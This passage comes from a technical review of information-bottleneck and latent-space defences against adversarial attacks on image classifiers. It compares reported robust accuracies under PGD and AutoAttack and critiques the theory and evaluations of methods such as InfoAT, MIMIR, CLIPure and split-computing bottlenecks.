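The 34.85% robust accuracy depends heavily on the choice of λₓ. It was reached at λₓ = 0.006, and robust accuracy was 23.73% at 0.005, 15.80% at 0.007 and 8.43% at 0.008. It was also measured with PGD, which may have missed adversarial examples. Wang and colleagues describe the gain without adversarial training as modest.

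The combination of HSIC terms and adversarial training was tested with AutoAttack, at a perturbation budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other datasets. Each table cell gives robust accuracy without and with the HSIC terms, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset and network | PGD training | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 86.62% → 91.57% | 89.66% → 89.99% | 88.36% → 89.99% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 43.42% → 44.46% | 49.38% → 49.43% | 47.97% → 48.21% |
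| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 47.25% → 47.60% | 52.71% → 53.53% | 45.48% → 46.99% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 20.91% → 21.61% | 26.91% → 27.46% | 25.09% → 25.21% |

Every change is positive, but the gain on the two CIFAR datasets averages only 0.6 percentage points. Switching from PGD training to TRADES, with no information term, gained 5.5 to 6 points on the same networks.

The two terms also help here only when used together. With TRADES and the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, the label term alone lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 52.71% to 51.50%, and the input term alone lowered it to 45.33%.

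### Dropping features with little label information

In *IB-RAR*, Xu, Perin and Picek (2023) use the same two HSIC terms but apply them only to layers where they improved robustness in a trial. In VGG16, a convolutional network, these were the last convolutional block and the two fully connected layers after it. They also measure how strongly each channel of the last convolutional layer depends on the label, and set the 5% of channels with the weakest dependence to zero.

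Without adversarial training, VGG16 had 0.10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 10-step PGD. Adding the two HSIC terms raised this to 12.39%, and adding the channel filter as well raised it to 35.86%. The filter without the HSIC terms gave 0.16%, and the label term alone gave 0.06%. With both HSIC terms and the filter, ResNet-18 reached only 5.37%. An attack designed to exploit the new loss also lowered the accuracy of the network trained without adversarial examples.

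Adding IB-RAR to adversarial training changed PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 by between −0.3 and +2.8 points, depending on the network and the training method. The gains on CIFAR-100 were 7 to 11 points, but the baselines were unusually weak. The baseline WideResNet with PGD training scored 9.74%, while Wang and colleagues got 26.05% from the same architecture under 10-step PGD at the same budget. Even the best IB-RAR result, 23.44%, is lower, so a poorly trained baseline may account for much of the gain.

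The main tests used five gradient-based attacks and did not include AutoAttack. One of the five, the Carlini–Wagner attack, had little effect in some cases. On a ResNet-18 with PGD training, it reduced accuracy from 75.05% to 74.09%, while PGD reduced accuracy to 45.21%.

The channel filter ranks features by how strongly they depend on the label in unperturbed images, so it does not penalize the predictive but fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described. It can help by removing channels that contribute little to ordinary accuracy but let an attacker change the output.

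### What InfoAT measures

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *InfoAT* that images with higher mutual information with their own latent representations are easier to attack and need smaller perturbations. This quantity measures information about the input rather than the label. Their explanation is that a representation with a lot of detail about the image also contains redundant and fragile features.

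They cannot compute this quantity for a single image, so they replace it with the entropy of the class probabilities that the network predicts for the image. They justify this with the data processing inequality:

I(X;Z) ≥ I(X;Ŷ) = H(Ŷ) − H(Ŷ|X).

A deterministic network always gives the same image the same label, so the derivation sets H(Ŷ|X) to zero and keeps H(Ŷ). But H(Ŷ) is the entropy of the predicted labels across all images. The entropy of the probabilities for one image belongs to H(Ŷ|X), which has a minus sign and was set to zero.

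The substitute measures how unsure the network is. An image with predicted probabilities of 99% and 1% has an entropy of 0.08 bits, and one with 50% and 50% has 1 bit. Images the network is unsure about usually lie near a decision boundary, where a small perturbation is enough to change the predicted label. The margin condition therefore predicts the same pattern without reference to how much detail Z contains.

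For a clean image x and its adversarial version x′, with predicted probabilities p(x) and p(x′), InfoAT minimises

CE(p(x′), y) + λ H(p(x)) ‖p(x′) − p(x)‖² − β H(p(x′)),

where CE is the usual log loss. The middle term penalises a difference between the two predictions, and does so more strongly when the network is unsure about the clean image. The last term discourages confident predictions on adversarial images.

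The choice of attack makes a large difference to the results. These are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Training method | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 51.47% | 47.25% |
| TRADES | 53.92% | 49.59% |
| MART | 56.01% | 48.45% |
| MART with InfoAT's weights | 56.69% | 48.50% |
| InfoAT | 57.95% | 49.67% |

InfoAT's lead over TRADES falls from 4 points under PGD to 0.08 under AutoAttack. Weighting images by entropy, the only difference between the two MART rows, has an effect of 0.05 points under AutoAttack. In Xu and colleagues' other settings, this effect ranged from −0.17 points on CIFAR-100 to +0.90 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

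A neural network can also estimate the mutual information between images and their representations. It gives one value for a whole batch, so it cannot be used to identify individual hard images. The best version tested with this estimator still reached 57.76% accuracy under PGD, 0.19 points below InfoAT.

### Penalising information about adversarial images

*MIMIR* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) adds a pre-training stage without labels to the adversarial training of vision transformers, which are networks that process an image as a set of patches. An encoder receives an adversarial image with 75% of its patches hidden, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the clean image. The loss is the reconstruction error plus λ I(X′;Z), where X′ is the adversarial image and HSIC is used in place of mutual information. After pre-training, a classifier head replaces the decoder, and ordinary adversarial training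 fine-tunes the network.

The theoretical argument uses Fano's inequality. Suppose an ordinary classifier labels both the adversarial image and the reconstruction. If the reconstruction no longer contains the perturbation, the two labels should often differ, and the inequality implies that they must differ often when I(X′;Z) is low. However, with ten equally common predicted labels, a blank reconstruction would also produce different labels 90% of the time. The bound therefore cannot distinguish removing the perturbation from removing the whole image, and only the reconstruction error prevents the latter.

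On CIFAR-10, a small transformer adversarially trained from scratch reached 26.17% accuracy under AutoAttack, and adding MIMIR pre-training raised this to 53.18%. Most of the improvement comes from pre-training, not the information penalty. In an ablation on a smaller transformer, accuracy under PGD was 42.31% after ordinary masked pre-training and 46.28% after pre-training on adversarial images, and adding the penalty to the latter raised it to 47.60%.

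The penalty had a similar effect on ImageNet, raising accuracy under AutoAttack from 36.90% to 38.16% at a budget of 4/255. Using a better attack during fine-tuning and 300 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 100 then raised it to 46.10%.

The weight of the penalty also affects accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 ablation, a weight 100 times larger lowered accuracy to 43.17%, and one ten times smaller gave 46.19%, about the same as no penalty. Pre-training alone provides almost no robustness. After 50 epochs of fine-tuning on clean images, the MIMIR network had 0.28% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, and a network with ordinary masked pre-training had 0.29%.

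### Bottleneck distillation

Distillation trains a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher". In information bottleneck distillation (IBD), which Kuang and colleagues proposed in 2023, the teacher is an adversarially trained network. The student learns to match the teacher's class probabilities and latent features on adversarial images. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) adds a second teacher trained only on clean images. In Double Distillation, the clean teacher provides class probabilities for clean images. In Joint Distillation, it also provides latent features.

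These methods match class probabilities and features as substitutes for keeping label information and compressing the input, respectively, without computing mutual information. But a student that copies a teacher's features compresses the input only as much as the teacher does.

Takahashi and colleagues compare the new methods with several earlier ones, including HBaR and InfoAT.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
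|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 83.40% | 47.76% | 25.48% |
| TRADES | 83.51% | 49.75% | 24.94% |
| HBaR | 85.07% | 49.75% | 25.25% |
| InfoAT | 83.99% | 49.78% | 25.52% |
| RSLAD | 83.40% | 51.49% | 28.39% |
| IBD | 83.62% | 51.78% | 29.04% |
| Double Distillation | 84.08% | 51.69% | 28.26% |
| Joint Distillation | 84.02% | 51.89% | 28.79% |

On CIFAR-10, HBaR and InfoAT are within 0.03 points of TRADES. The bottleneck methods that use distillation do better, but so does RSLAD, which is trained on a robust teacher's class probabilities without a bottleneck term. No bottleneck method beats RSLAD by more than 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 or 0.65 on CIFAR-100, so the improvement more likely comes from the robust teacher than from the bottleneck.

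The second teacher raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 0.4 points over IBD and hardly changed robust accuracy. Takahashi and colleagues also tested the attention module, which learns how strongly to match each pair of teacher and student layers. In one training set-up, the module's weights all became nearly equal. Removing the module in that set-up lowered Joint Distillation's AutoAttack accuracy from 51.89% to 51.36% but raised IBD's from 51.81% to 51.93%.

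### Opposite terms that both report gains

IB-RAR keeps the features most dependent on the label, while *Guess First to Enable Better Compression and Adversarial Robustness* penalises label information in the representation. Both can work because the "Guess First" network is also given a guess at the label. It attaches each candidate label to an early representation of the image and runs every combination through the remaining layers, which only have to score how well the label fits the image. The network then picks the candidate with the highest score.

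Suppose there are two classes, cat and dog, the guess is a coin flip, and Z is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if not. Z alone has no label information, because the guess is equally likely to be right for a cat or a dog. Z and the guess together determine the label, as the two coin flips do in the XOR example. IB-RAR has no such guess, so its last convolutional layer has to keep the label information.

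"Guess First" tests its penalty only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, and without adversarial training. The penalty uses maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel-based distance between distributions, instead of mutual information. In one variant on MNIST, it raised accuracy under white-box PGD from 26.2% to 38.0% at a budget of 0.15, and from 4.8% to 7.4% at 0.3.

A second variant, with a different training objective, appears much stronger under white-box attack, but that result overstates its robustness. At 0.3, the penalty raised its white-box accuracy from 29.7% to 50.0%. Black-box PGD reduced the same penalised network to 27.0%, so the white-box attack must have missed many adversarial examples. The paper acknowledges that this objective may mask gradients.

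The stated aims of InfoAT and MIMIR conflict more directly. InfoAT's last term is meant to raise the mutual information between an adversarial image and its representation, which is similar to maximising worst-case mutual information. MIMIR is meant to lower that same quantity. In practice, though, InfoAT raises the entropy of a classifier's predictions, and MIMIR lowers a kernel measure of dependence in an encoder that has not yet been trained on labels. One network could do both, so a gain from one method does not contradict a gain from the other.

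Opposite terms can also succeed more easily because the gains are small. PGD training alone raises ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack from about zero to between 43% and 48%, and the information terms typically add a percentage point or less. Each term also has at least one weight to tune, and for HBaR and MIMIR, a poor choice removes the gain or makes the network less robust than without the term.

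## Defences that detect, purify or train in a latent space

Information terms act on a network through its training loss. Other defences act more directly on the latent representation Z. They inspect it for signs of an attack, correct it before the head classifies it, or perturb it during training. None of the reasons given for using a latent space in these defences relies on Z having more label information than the image.

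### Detecting attacks by comparing neighbours

*Deep Latent Defence* starts with an adversarially trained network and adds a detector in four steps:

1. Freeze the network and attach an encoder to each of its first few layers (three for MNIST, two for SVHN). Each encoder compresses the layer's output to a short vector, with 10 coordinates for MNIST and 100 for SVHN.
2. Train the encoders so that the network can still classify the image from this vector, and so that images of the same class lie close together.
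3. Store the latent vectors of the training images, leaving out any that the network misclassifies.
4. For each test image, find the ten nearest training images in each latent space and count how many have a different label from the one the network predicts. If the total exceeds a threshold, flag the image as adversarial.

The clustering in step 2 comes from a contrastive loss, which compares images in pairs and, unlike mutual information, depends on the distance between their latent vectors. If D is the Euclidean distance between two latent vectors, the loss is ½D² for two images of the same class and ½ max(0, 1 − D)² for two images of different classes. The second term is zero once the vectors are at least one unit apart.

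The paper uses hidden layers because they might provide evidence of an attack that is missing from the input and the final prediction. Early layers work best, because an adversarial image looks more and more like the wrong class as it passes through the network. Larger latent spaces gave fewer false alarms but missed more attacks, which the paper explains by saying that a larger space preserves both the class information and the perturbation. On this account, a small latent space is useful because it discards information, which is closer to the case for compression than to premise 1.

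The results use a more generous measure than robust accuracy. The defence counts as successful if the network classifies the attacked image correctly or the detector flags it.

| Dataset | Attack | Network alone | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One step | 95.64% | 98.40% |
| MNIST | PGD | 91.20% | 97.56% |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 11.73% | 96.10% |
| MNIST | Adaptive | 92.65% | 95.62% |
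| SVHN | One step | 65.56% | 94.59% |
| SVHN | PGD | 22.59% | 79.69% |
| SVHN | Carlini–Wagner | 3.24% | 99.41% |
| SVHN | Adaptive | 28.89% | 51.32% |

Only the adaptive attack takes the detector into account. It searches for a misclassified image whose latent vectors also lie near the wrong class, so that the neighbours' labels match the wrong prediction. On SVHN, this reduces the success rate from 79.69% to 51.32%. The network alone does slightly better under the adaptive attack than under PGD, because the attacker has to compromise between the two aims.

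The detector's own contribution falls even more sharply. On SVHN, it flagged about 74% of the images that fooled the network under PGD, but only about 32% under the adaptive attack. It also flagged 10% of unperturbed test images. Flagging 10% of all images at random would have raised the score under the adaptive attack from 28.89% to 36%, so only about 15 of the 22 points gained reflect real detection. The 51.32% score with the detector comes from a single adaptive attack, and a better one might evade the detector more often.

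### Purification and the low-dimension argument

Purification changes a suspect input to undo the perturbation before classification. *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) justifies its method with a version of premise 3. It assumes that images lie on or near a surface of much lower dimension than the pixel space (the manifold hypothesis), and it cites Goodfellow and colleagues for the view that high-dimensional data are easier to attack.

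The network is a variational autoencoder with a classifier head. It has the same kind of noisy encoder as VIB, plus a decoder that reconstructs the image from Z. At test time, the method searches for a change to the image, of at most 8/255 per pixel value, that makes the image easier to reconstruct and its latent vector more typical.

Yang and colleagues prove that this can work under certain conditions. Let τ be the distance within which an ideal, human-level classifier always gives an image its correct label, and let κ be a limit on the error when the autoencoder reconstructs a clean image. Suppose also that the head always gives a latent vector the label that the ideal classifier would give the decoded image. The defence then withstands any perturbation of up to

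(τ − κ)/2,

provided that the purifier finds a change no larger than this that brings the reconstruction error down to κ or less. Such a change always exists, because reversing the perturbation is one.

In the proof, the attack and the purifier each move the image by at most (τ − κ)/2, so the purified image is within τ − κ of the original. Its reconstruction is at most κ further away, and so within τ of the original. The ideal classifier therefore gives the reconstruction the correct label, and the head predicts the same label.

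The latent dimension does not appear in this bound. The guarantee depends on good reconstructions and on agreement between the head and the decoder, which Yang and colleagues can only approximate. Their experiments also suggest that a low dimension is not enough. They compared the variational autoencoder with an ordinary one on CIFAR-10, using small networks and purifying the inputs to both by reducing the reconstruction error alone. Under an adaptive attack, the variational version kept 43.02% accuracy and the ordinary one 0.70%. They attribute the difference to a lack of agreement between the ordinary autoencoder's head and decoder.

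With a larger network, purification raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.04% to 63.16% when the attack did not account for the purifier. An adaptive attack, which did account for it, reduced this to 57.15%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.82% to 85.12%. The 57.15% may still overstate robustness, because the adaptive attack only approximated how the purifier would respond to a changed image.

### CLIPure: correcting the latent vector itself

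CLIPure, a defence from 2025, purifies Z instead of the pixels. It uses CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into the same latent space. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its latent vector with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the caption at the smallest angle. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it requires no training on the classes in question.

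CLIPure adjusts the direction of an image's latent vector in ten steps to make it more likely, then classifies the result as usual. One version, CLIPure-Diff, estimates likelihood with a generative model of CLIP's image vectors. The other, CLIPure-Cos, uses the similarity between the image and a caption with no class name, "a photo of a", and adds only 14% to CLIP's running time.

Its developers justify the choice of space with a quantity they call purification risk. They model an attack as a random process that gradually turns clean images into adversarial ones, and purification as a process running the other way. The risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two processes. Over a short time step, they derive

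risk = ½ s² E[‖∇ log p(x′)‖²] − KL(p_adv ‖ p_clean),

where x′ is an attacked image, p is the likelihood of clean images, s² is the variance of the random noise over the step, and p_adv and p_clean are the distributions of attacked and clean images. The risk is low if the likelihood changes gently around attacked images and if attacked and clean images are easy to tell apart.

The developers then measured how well likelihood scores separated the two groups. A strong generative model of pixels hardly separated them, while in CLIP's latent space the measured divergence was several orders of magnitude larger. They concluded that purification should be less risky in the latent space. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of defences for models like CLIP, accepted this as "a solid theoretical basis" for defending there.

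The argument concerns information other than label information. It also conflicts with the data processing inequality, which applies to the Kullback–Leibler divergence as well. If clean and attacked images pass through the same encoder, the divergence between their distributions can fall or stay the same but cannot rise. The larger measured value must therefore come from the likelihood score, which detects the difference better in one space than in the other. This resembles the repair of premise 1 with usable information, where the advantage of Z depends on the tool used to read it. An attacker who knows the score can also look for adversarial images that score as likely, so a large separation on one set of attacks does not guarantee a large separation on another.

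A large shift in latent space is not clearly a good sign either, because it may mean that the encoder has turned a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in Z.

### Retesting CLIPure

In the original tests on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, CLIPure-Cos had 91.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and CLIPure-Diff had 88.0%, compared with 0% for undefended CLIP. On ImageNet, at 4/255, CLIPure-Cos reached 72.6%, while the best adversarially trained network in the comparison reached 59.6%. But the tests left out the part of AutoAttack that needs no gradients.

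Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, repeated the CIFAR-10 test of CLIPure with correct gradients, and the accuracy of both versions fell to 0.0%. CLIPure purifies by running a small optimisation, so an attacker needs to calculate how the result of that optimisation changes with the image. The original test got this calculation wrong because it treated part of each purification step as fixed. The attack therefore followed misleading gradients, which is a case of accidental gradient obfuscation.

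CLIPure's developers have since acknowledged the error. When they retested CLIPure-Cos with a gradient-free attack, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was less than 4%. CLIPure-Diff averaged about 59% over 13 datasets under the same attack, which they still present as evidence for latent purification. However, an attack with approximate gradients reduced CLIPure-Diff's accuracy to 0.1%, so both versions have a robust accuracy close to zero.

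The failure of CLIPure-Cos has a simple geometric explanation. Each step rescales the image's latent vector z and adds a multiple of the blank caption's vector b, so the result always has the form αz + βb. The score for a class whose caption has the vector t is then proportional to

α(z·t) + β(b·t).

If the blank caption is about equally similar to every class caption, the second term is nearly the same for all classes and does not affect which one scores highest. CLIPure's steps are so large that α changes sign at each one, and after ten steps it is positive again. The class that scores highest before purification therefore tends to score highest afterwards, whether or not it is correct. The developers also found that the vector swings back and forth and ends up close to its original direction. This explains both the high clean accuracy and the lack of protection.

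Wesego and Rooshenas point out that the result does not rule out every defence that optimises at test time. Their method, which purifies pixels, reached 88.56% on CIFAR-10 under an attack that approximated the purifier's gradients. But *You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* (2026) found problems beyond CLIPure. It tested a range of test-time defences for CLIP with an attack designed around their shared assumptions, and robustness fell markedly across 13 datasets.

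Newer work has not always adopted stricter tests. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) evaluates a test-time defence for CLIP with PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack, but every attack targets the undefended model. The results therefore apply only to an attacker who does not know about the defence.

### Training on perturbed hidden layers

Latent adversarial training changes the network instead of adding a detector or purifier. In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) first cut adversarially trained networks at various layers and perturbed the hidden vector at the cut. The part after the cut was usually less robust than the whole network.

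Kumari and colleagues base their explanation on how much the network stretches distances, and do not mention information. If the encoder stretches distances by at most L₁ and the head by at most L₂, the whole network stretches them by at most L₁ × L₂, so reducing either factor lowers this limit. Adversarial training had reduced the estimated stretching of the whole network, but they found no consistent reduction in the later parts on their own and saw room for improvement there.

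The test may exaggerate the weakness of hidden layers. It based each layer's budget on the largest change that an adversarial image caused in any coordinate, averaged over images. It then let every coordinate change by up to that budget at once. Many of the resulting vectors may be impossible to produce by changing an image within the original budget.

Latent adversarial training takes an adversarially trained network and continues training it for a few passes through the data with the loss

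ω × (loss on adversarial images) + (1 − ω) × (loss on adversarially perturbed hidden vectors),

where ω sets the balance between the two. Kumari and colleagues compared it with the same amount of extra ordinary adversarial training. The accuracies under attack are for 10-step PGD on the CIFAR datasets and SVHN, 8 steps on Restricted ImageNet and 40 steps on MNIST.

| Dataset | PGD, ordinary adversarial training | PGD, latent adversarial training | Clean, ordinary adversarial training | Clean, latent adversarial training |
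|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.12% | 53.84% | 87.27% | 87.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.72% | 27.03% | 60.38% | 60.94% |
| SVHN | 54.58% | 60.23% | 91.88% | 91.65% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 17.52% | 22.00% | 91.83% | 89.86% |
| MNIST | 93.75% | 94.21% | 98.40% | 98.38% |

Replacing the adversarial perturbation in the hidden layer with random noise gave 46.99% on CIFAR-10, no better than ordinary adversarial training. The gain therefore seems to come from training against the worst changes to the hidden vector, not from adding noise to it.

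Latent adversarial training's gain of almost 7 points on CIFAR-10 is larger than most information terms achieve, and it is about the same when PGD runs for 100 steps instead of 10. But these tests all used PGD, and the results are for whichever layer worked best on each dataset. InfoAT's lead over TRADES almost vanished under AutoAttack, so this gain needs to be tested with AutoAttack too.

### The encoder is still exposed

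In all of these designs, the attacker can still change the image and use the encoder's gradients to predict how Z will change. By the margin and stretching condition, wide margins in latent space do not protect against the attack if the encoder turns a small change in the image into a change in Z larger than the margin.

*LAFEAT* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2021) tested seven published defences that had reported high robustness under PGD. Its attack changed the image within the usual budget, but aimed to disrupt a hidden layer instead of the final output. The latent features were surprisingly easy to disturb, and the errors carried through to the final prediction. Yu and colleagues suggest that a network's loss can look flat around an image even when its latent features are not. These defences may have looked stronger than they were because PGD followed poor gradients, so the results do not show that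 every robust network has unstable hidden layers.

Image generators allow a more direct comparison between an encoder and the components after it. In a latent diffusion model, an encoder compresses an image into Z, and a second network, the denoiser, generates or edits images by removing noise from Z. *Toward Effective Protection Against Diffusion Based Mimicry Through Score Distillation* (Xue, Liang and colleagues, 2023) studied small adversarial perturbations that artists and photographers can add to their pictures to prevent such models from imitating their work.

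Xue and colleagues put the pixels and Z on a common scale and found that, with three existing protection methods, the largest change in Z could be ten times the largest change in the pixels. The edited images showed much the same distortions as images passed through only the encoder and decoder. They also perturbed Z directly, with a budget nearly ten times the pixel budget, and the denoiser still worked reasonably well. They conclude that the encoder is the weak point and the denoiser is much more robust.

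The factor of ten depends on how Xue and colleagues scaled the two spaces, and generating images is a different task from classifying them. The denoiser's robustness is also less certain than the encoder's weakness. Xue and colleagues report that the denoiser's gradients were weak and unstable, and suggest that its random inputs may make it hard to attack. Both are known causes of gradient obfuscation. Even if the denoiser is robust, it did not protect the system, because the attacker could do enough damage through the encoder.

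A small latent space with meaningful coordinates has the same problem. A concept bottleneck model first estimates human-readable features of an image, such as whether a bird has a curved beak, and then predicts the label from these features alone. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, trained one on 15 bird species with 312 concepts, each scored from 0 to 1, and calculated the smallest change to the concept scores that would change the label. The average Euclidean distance was 0.46, compared with 1 for switching a single concept from absent to present.

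Sridhar's defence, SPECTRA, adds a training term that rewards larger values of this distance. The abstract reports that the distance rose to more than 4,200 and that accuracy stayed within 2.2% of the original, but the detailed results show that these figures come from different settings. Accuracy fell from 72.2% to 61.6% in the setting with a distance of about 4,250, and the setting that kept accuracy at 70.2% had a distance of 14.3.

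The larger figure probably reflects a problem with how the distance is calculated. It cannot be a realistic measure of safety, because the 312 concept scores lie between 0 and 1, so no two sets of scores can be more than √312, or about 17.7, apart. If most images needed a change of thousands to alter their label, the head would have to give every image the same label, and it could not be 61.6% accurate on 15 species.

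Sridhar also argues that greater distances in concept space make attacks on the pixels harder. The first step correctly uses the encoder's stretching factor L to show that a concept change of size d requires a pixel change of at least d/L. It does not follow that a larger concept change always needs a larger pixel change, as a further theorem claims. Suppose an encoder leaves one direction unchanged and shrinks another by a factor of 100. A concept change of 2 in the first direction needs a pixel change of 2, while a concept change of 1 in the second needs a pixel change of 100. SPECTRA measures all its distances in concept space, and its training term does not limit L, so a small pixel change could still cross a much wider margin in concept space.

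## Networks split at a bottleneck: attacking the input and attacking the latent representation

In split computing, a phone sends Z over a wireless link to a server, so an attacker on the link can change Z directly instead of changing the input image. Zhang, Abdi and Restuccia (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Latent Representations of Neural Networks*, argue that attacks on Z are less effective than attacks on the image. Their 2025 revision, *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing*, adds Ashdown as an author and restates the argument as a lemma, two theorems and a corollary.

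A split network usually has a narrow extra layer at the cut, which compresses Z so the phone transmits less. In the experiments, the attacker who changes Z on the link and the attacker who changes the image have the same numerical budget, ε.

### Label information and the finite-sample bound

Lemma 1 equates robustness at a layer with the layer's label information. Its proof, the derivation discussed under premise 2, establishes only an upper bound on I(Y;Ŷ).

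Theorem 1 builds on the finite-sample bound that Tishby and Zaslavsky used, in which the true and estimated label information differ by at most the order of K|Y|/√n. Zhang and colleagues give the two quantities new roles. The true value becomes I*, the label information of an ideal network that no attack can harm, and the estimate becomes that of the trained network. They then assume that an attack drives the information to the lower edge of the permitted range:

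I(Y;Z_adv) ≤ I*(Y;Z) − O(K|Y|/√n),

where Z_adv is the attacked representation.

The original bound does not support that step, because it does not cover inputs chosen by an attacker. The perturbation budget does not appear in the theorem, so the predicted damage is the same at ε = 0, where there is no attack, as at a budget large enough to replace Z completely. The penalty also shrinks to zero as n grows, which would make any network immune given enough training data. The averaged feature B in the problem from Tsipras and colleagues is a counterexample. Its distribution is known exactly, which is equivalent to having unlimited data, yet a shift of 0.1 removes all its label information.

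K is the number of distinct vectors that Z can equal, so the error term does not shrink in proportion to the number of coordinates. Zhang and colleagues assume that it does when they take the error term to be 21.33 times smaller for a latent space with 21.33 times fewer coordinates. If each coordinate has 256 possible values, going from 64 coordinates to 3 (the same ratio) reduces K from about 10¹⁵⁴ to about 17 million. The latent vectors in these networks are much longer, so the bound guarantees nothing at either size.

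### Equal information distortion

Theorem 2 is the direct comparison between the two attackers. It measures distortion by residual information, the label information in an encoder's input that is missing from its output. For a clean image X this is

I(X;Y|Z) = I(Y;X) − I(Y;Z).

Let X′ be an attacked image and Z′ the representation that the encoder computes from it. Zhang and colleagues suppose that the two attacks cause equal distortion:

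I(Y;X′) − I(Y;Z′) = I(Y;X) − I(Y;Z_adv).

The attacker computes X′ from X, so I(Y;X′) cannot exceed I(Y;X). It follows that I(Y;Z′) ≤ I(Y;Z_adv), so the latent attack leaves at least as much label information as the image attack.

The algebra is correct, but the definition of equal distortion decides the result. An image attack can lose label information in two places: when the attacker changes the image, and when the encoder processes it. The equation counts only the second loss. For a latent attack, it counts everything. An example with 1 bit of label information in the clean image shows the effect:

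| | Image attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lost when the attacker changes the image | 0.3 bits | 0 bits |
| Lost between the image and the final Z (the "distortion") | 0.2 bits | 0.2 bits |
| Left in Z | 0.5 bits | 0.8 bits |

The image attack does more harm here because it causes an extra 0.3 bits of damage that its distortion does not include. If the total losses were equal, the attacks would be equally harmful, since Z would hold the same amount of label information after either one. Under the theorem, the latent space also has no advantage when a person can still read the attacked image perfectly. The image then still determines its label, so I(Y;X′) = I(Y;X) and the inequality becomes an equality. This is normally the case for small perturbations of clear photographs.

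The proof also needs Y → X → X′ to be a Markov chain, meaning that the attacked image depends on the label only through the clean image. Standard attacks such as PGD can violate this because they use the true label to increase the loss. Suppose a smudged digit is equally likely to be a 1 or a 7. An attacker who knows the label makes a 1 look slightly more like a 7, and a 7 slightly more like a 1. The clean image holds no information about which digit it is, but the direction of the change reveals the label, so X′ holds 1 bit of information about it and the inequality I(Y;X′) ≤ I(Y;X) fails.

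This is a minor problem for clear images, because when the image determines the label, the label gives an attacker no additional information. The ImageNet experiments by Zhang and colleagues also include only images that the network classifies correctly, so an attacker could have used the network's own prediction instead of the true label, with the same result. The assumption is a real restriction for ambiguous images and for datasets with labelling errors.

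### The experiments

The revised paper includes a small test on MNIST. At ε = 0.10, the network's accuracy was 1.22% when the attacker changed the image and 20.58% when the attacker changed Z. Even the weaker latent attack left accuracy only about ten points above random guessing.

In this comparison, lower accuracy does not necessarily mean less mutual information with the label. With ten balanced classes, a classifier that is right only 1.22% of the time does much worse than guessing, so each prediction helps to rule out a class. By Fano's inequality, its predictions must hold at least 0.10 bits of label information, while the minimum for the classifier with 20.58% accuracy is only 0.07 bits. The paper's direct estimates of label information do not settle the comparison, because two of its five estimators return impossibly high values.

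The main experiments use 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet validation images. The six architectures are VGG16, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, each with and without a bottleneck at the cut. The six splitting methods differ in how they compress Z. Three train a bottleneck, one with ordinary labels and two with help from a teacher network. Two reduce the data size without a bottleneck, one by JPEG compression and the other by rounding values. The last combines a bottleneck with rounding and efficient coding. Of the ten attacks, four are white-box, three query the network for its scores, and three query it for only its top label.

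On a ResNet-152 with a bottleneck, at ε = 0.01, all ten attacks succeeded more often on the image than on the latent representation Z. Zhang and colleagues report an average difference in success rate of about 57%, and a difference of 88% for the Triangle Attack, which needs only the top label. They found a similar average difference across the six architectures at ε = 0.003.

The comparison of splitting methods at ε = 0.05 suggests that the bottleneck matters more than the use of a latent space. For the four methods with a bottleneck, the Square Attack's success rate was 79% higher on images than on Z, and the Triangle Attack's was 87% higher. For the two methods without one, the differences were 55.8% and 0.25%. The Triangle Attack therefore did almost equally well in both spaces without a bottleneck, although Theorem 2 does not exclude this case.

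Zhang and colleagues explain that these attacks search only a small part of the available space, which makes it harder to find an effective change in a compressed Z. But a failed search does not prove that no adversarial vector exists. For example, the Square Attack changes a square patch at a random position, which suits images but may not suit a latent vector. Zhang and colleagues left white-box attacks out of this comparison because distillation can obscure gradients, so it does not test how robust the bottlenecks are to an attacker with full knowledge.

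The experiments also varied the size of Z. The original ResNet-152 had 78.31% validation accuracy, and a version with a 12-channel bottleneck had 77.47%. Attacks on Z succeeded less often in the 12-channel version. Cutting the bottleneck to 3 channels lowered clean accuracy to 70.01%, and the attacks generally became more successful again. Theorem 1 fits this pattern, but it would fit almost any other, because less successful attacks can be explained by a fall in the penalty and more successful ones by a fall in the ideal value I*. The theorem gives no way to calculate the bottleneck size at which one effect outweighs the other.

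### Are the two budgets comparable?

Theorem 2 assumes equal information distortion, but the experiments use equal ε, and nothing connects the two. Suppose the phone multiplies every coordinate of Z by 100 before sending it, and the server divides by 100 on arrival. The predictions and the label information stay the same, and attacks on the image work exactly as before. But an attack on the transmitted Z with ε = 0.01 now has the effect that ε = 0.0001 had before, so this rescaling can make any network look robust to latent attacks.

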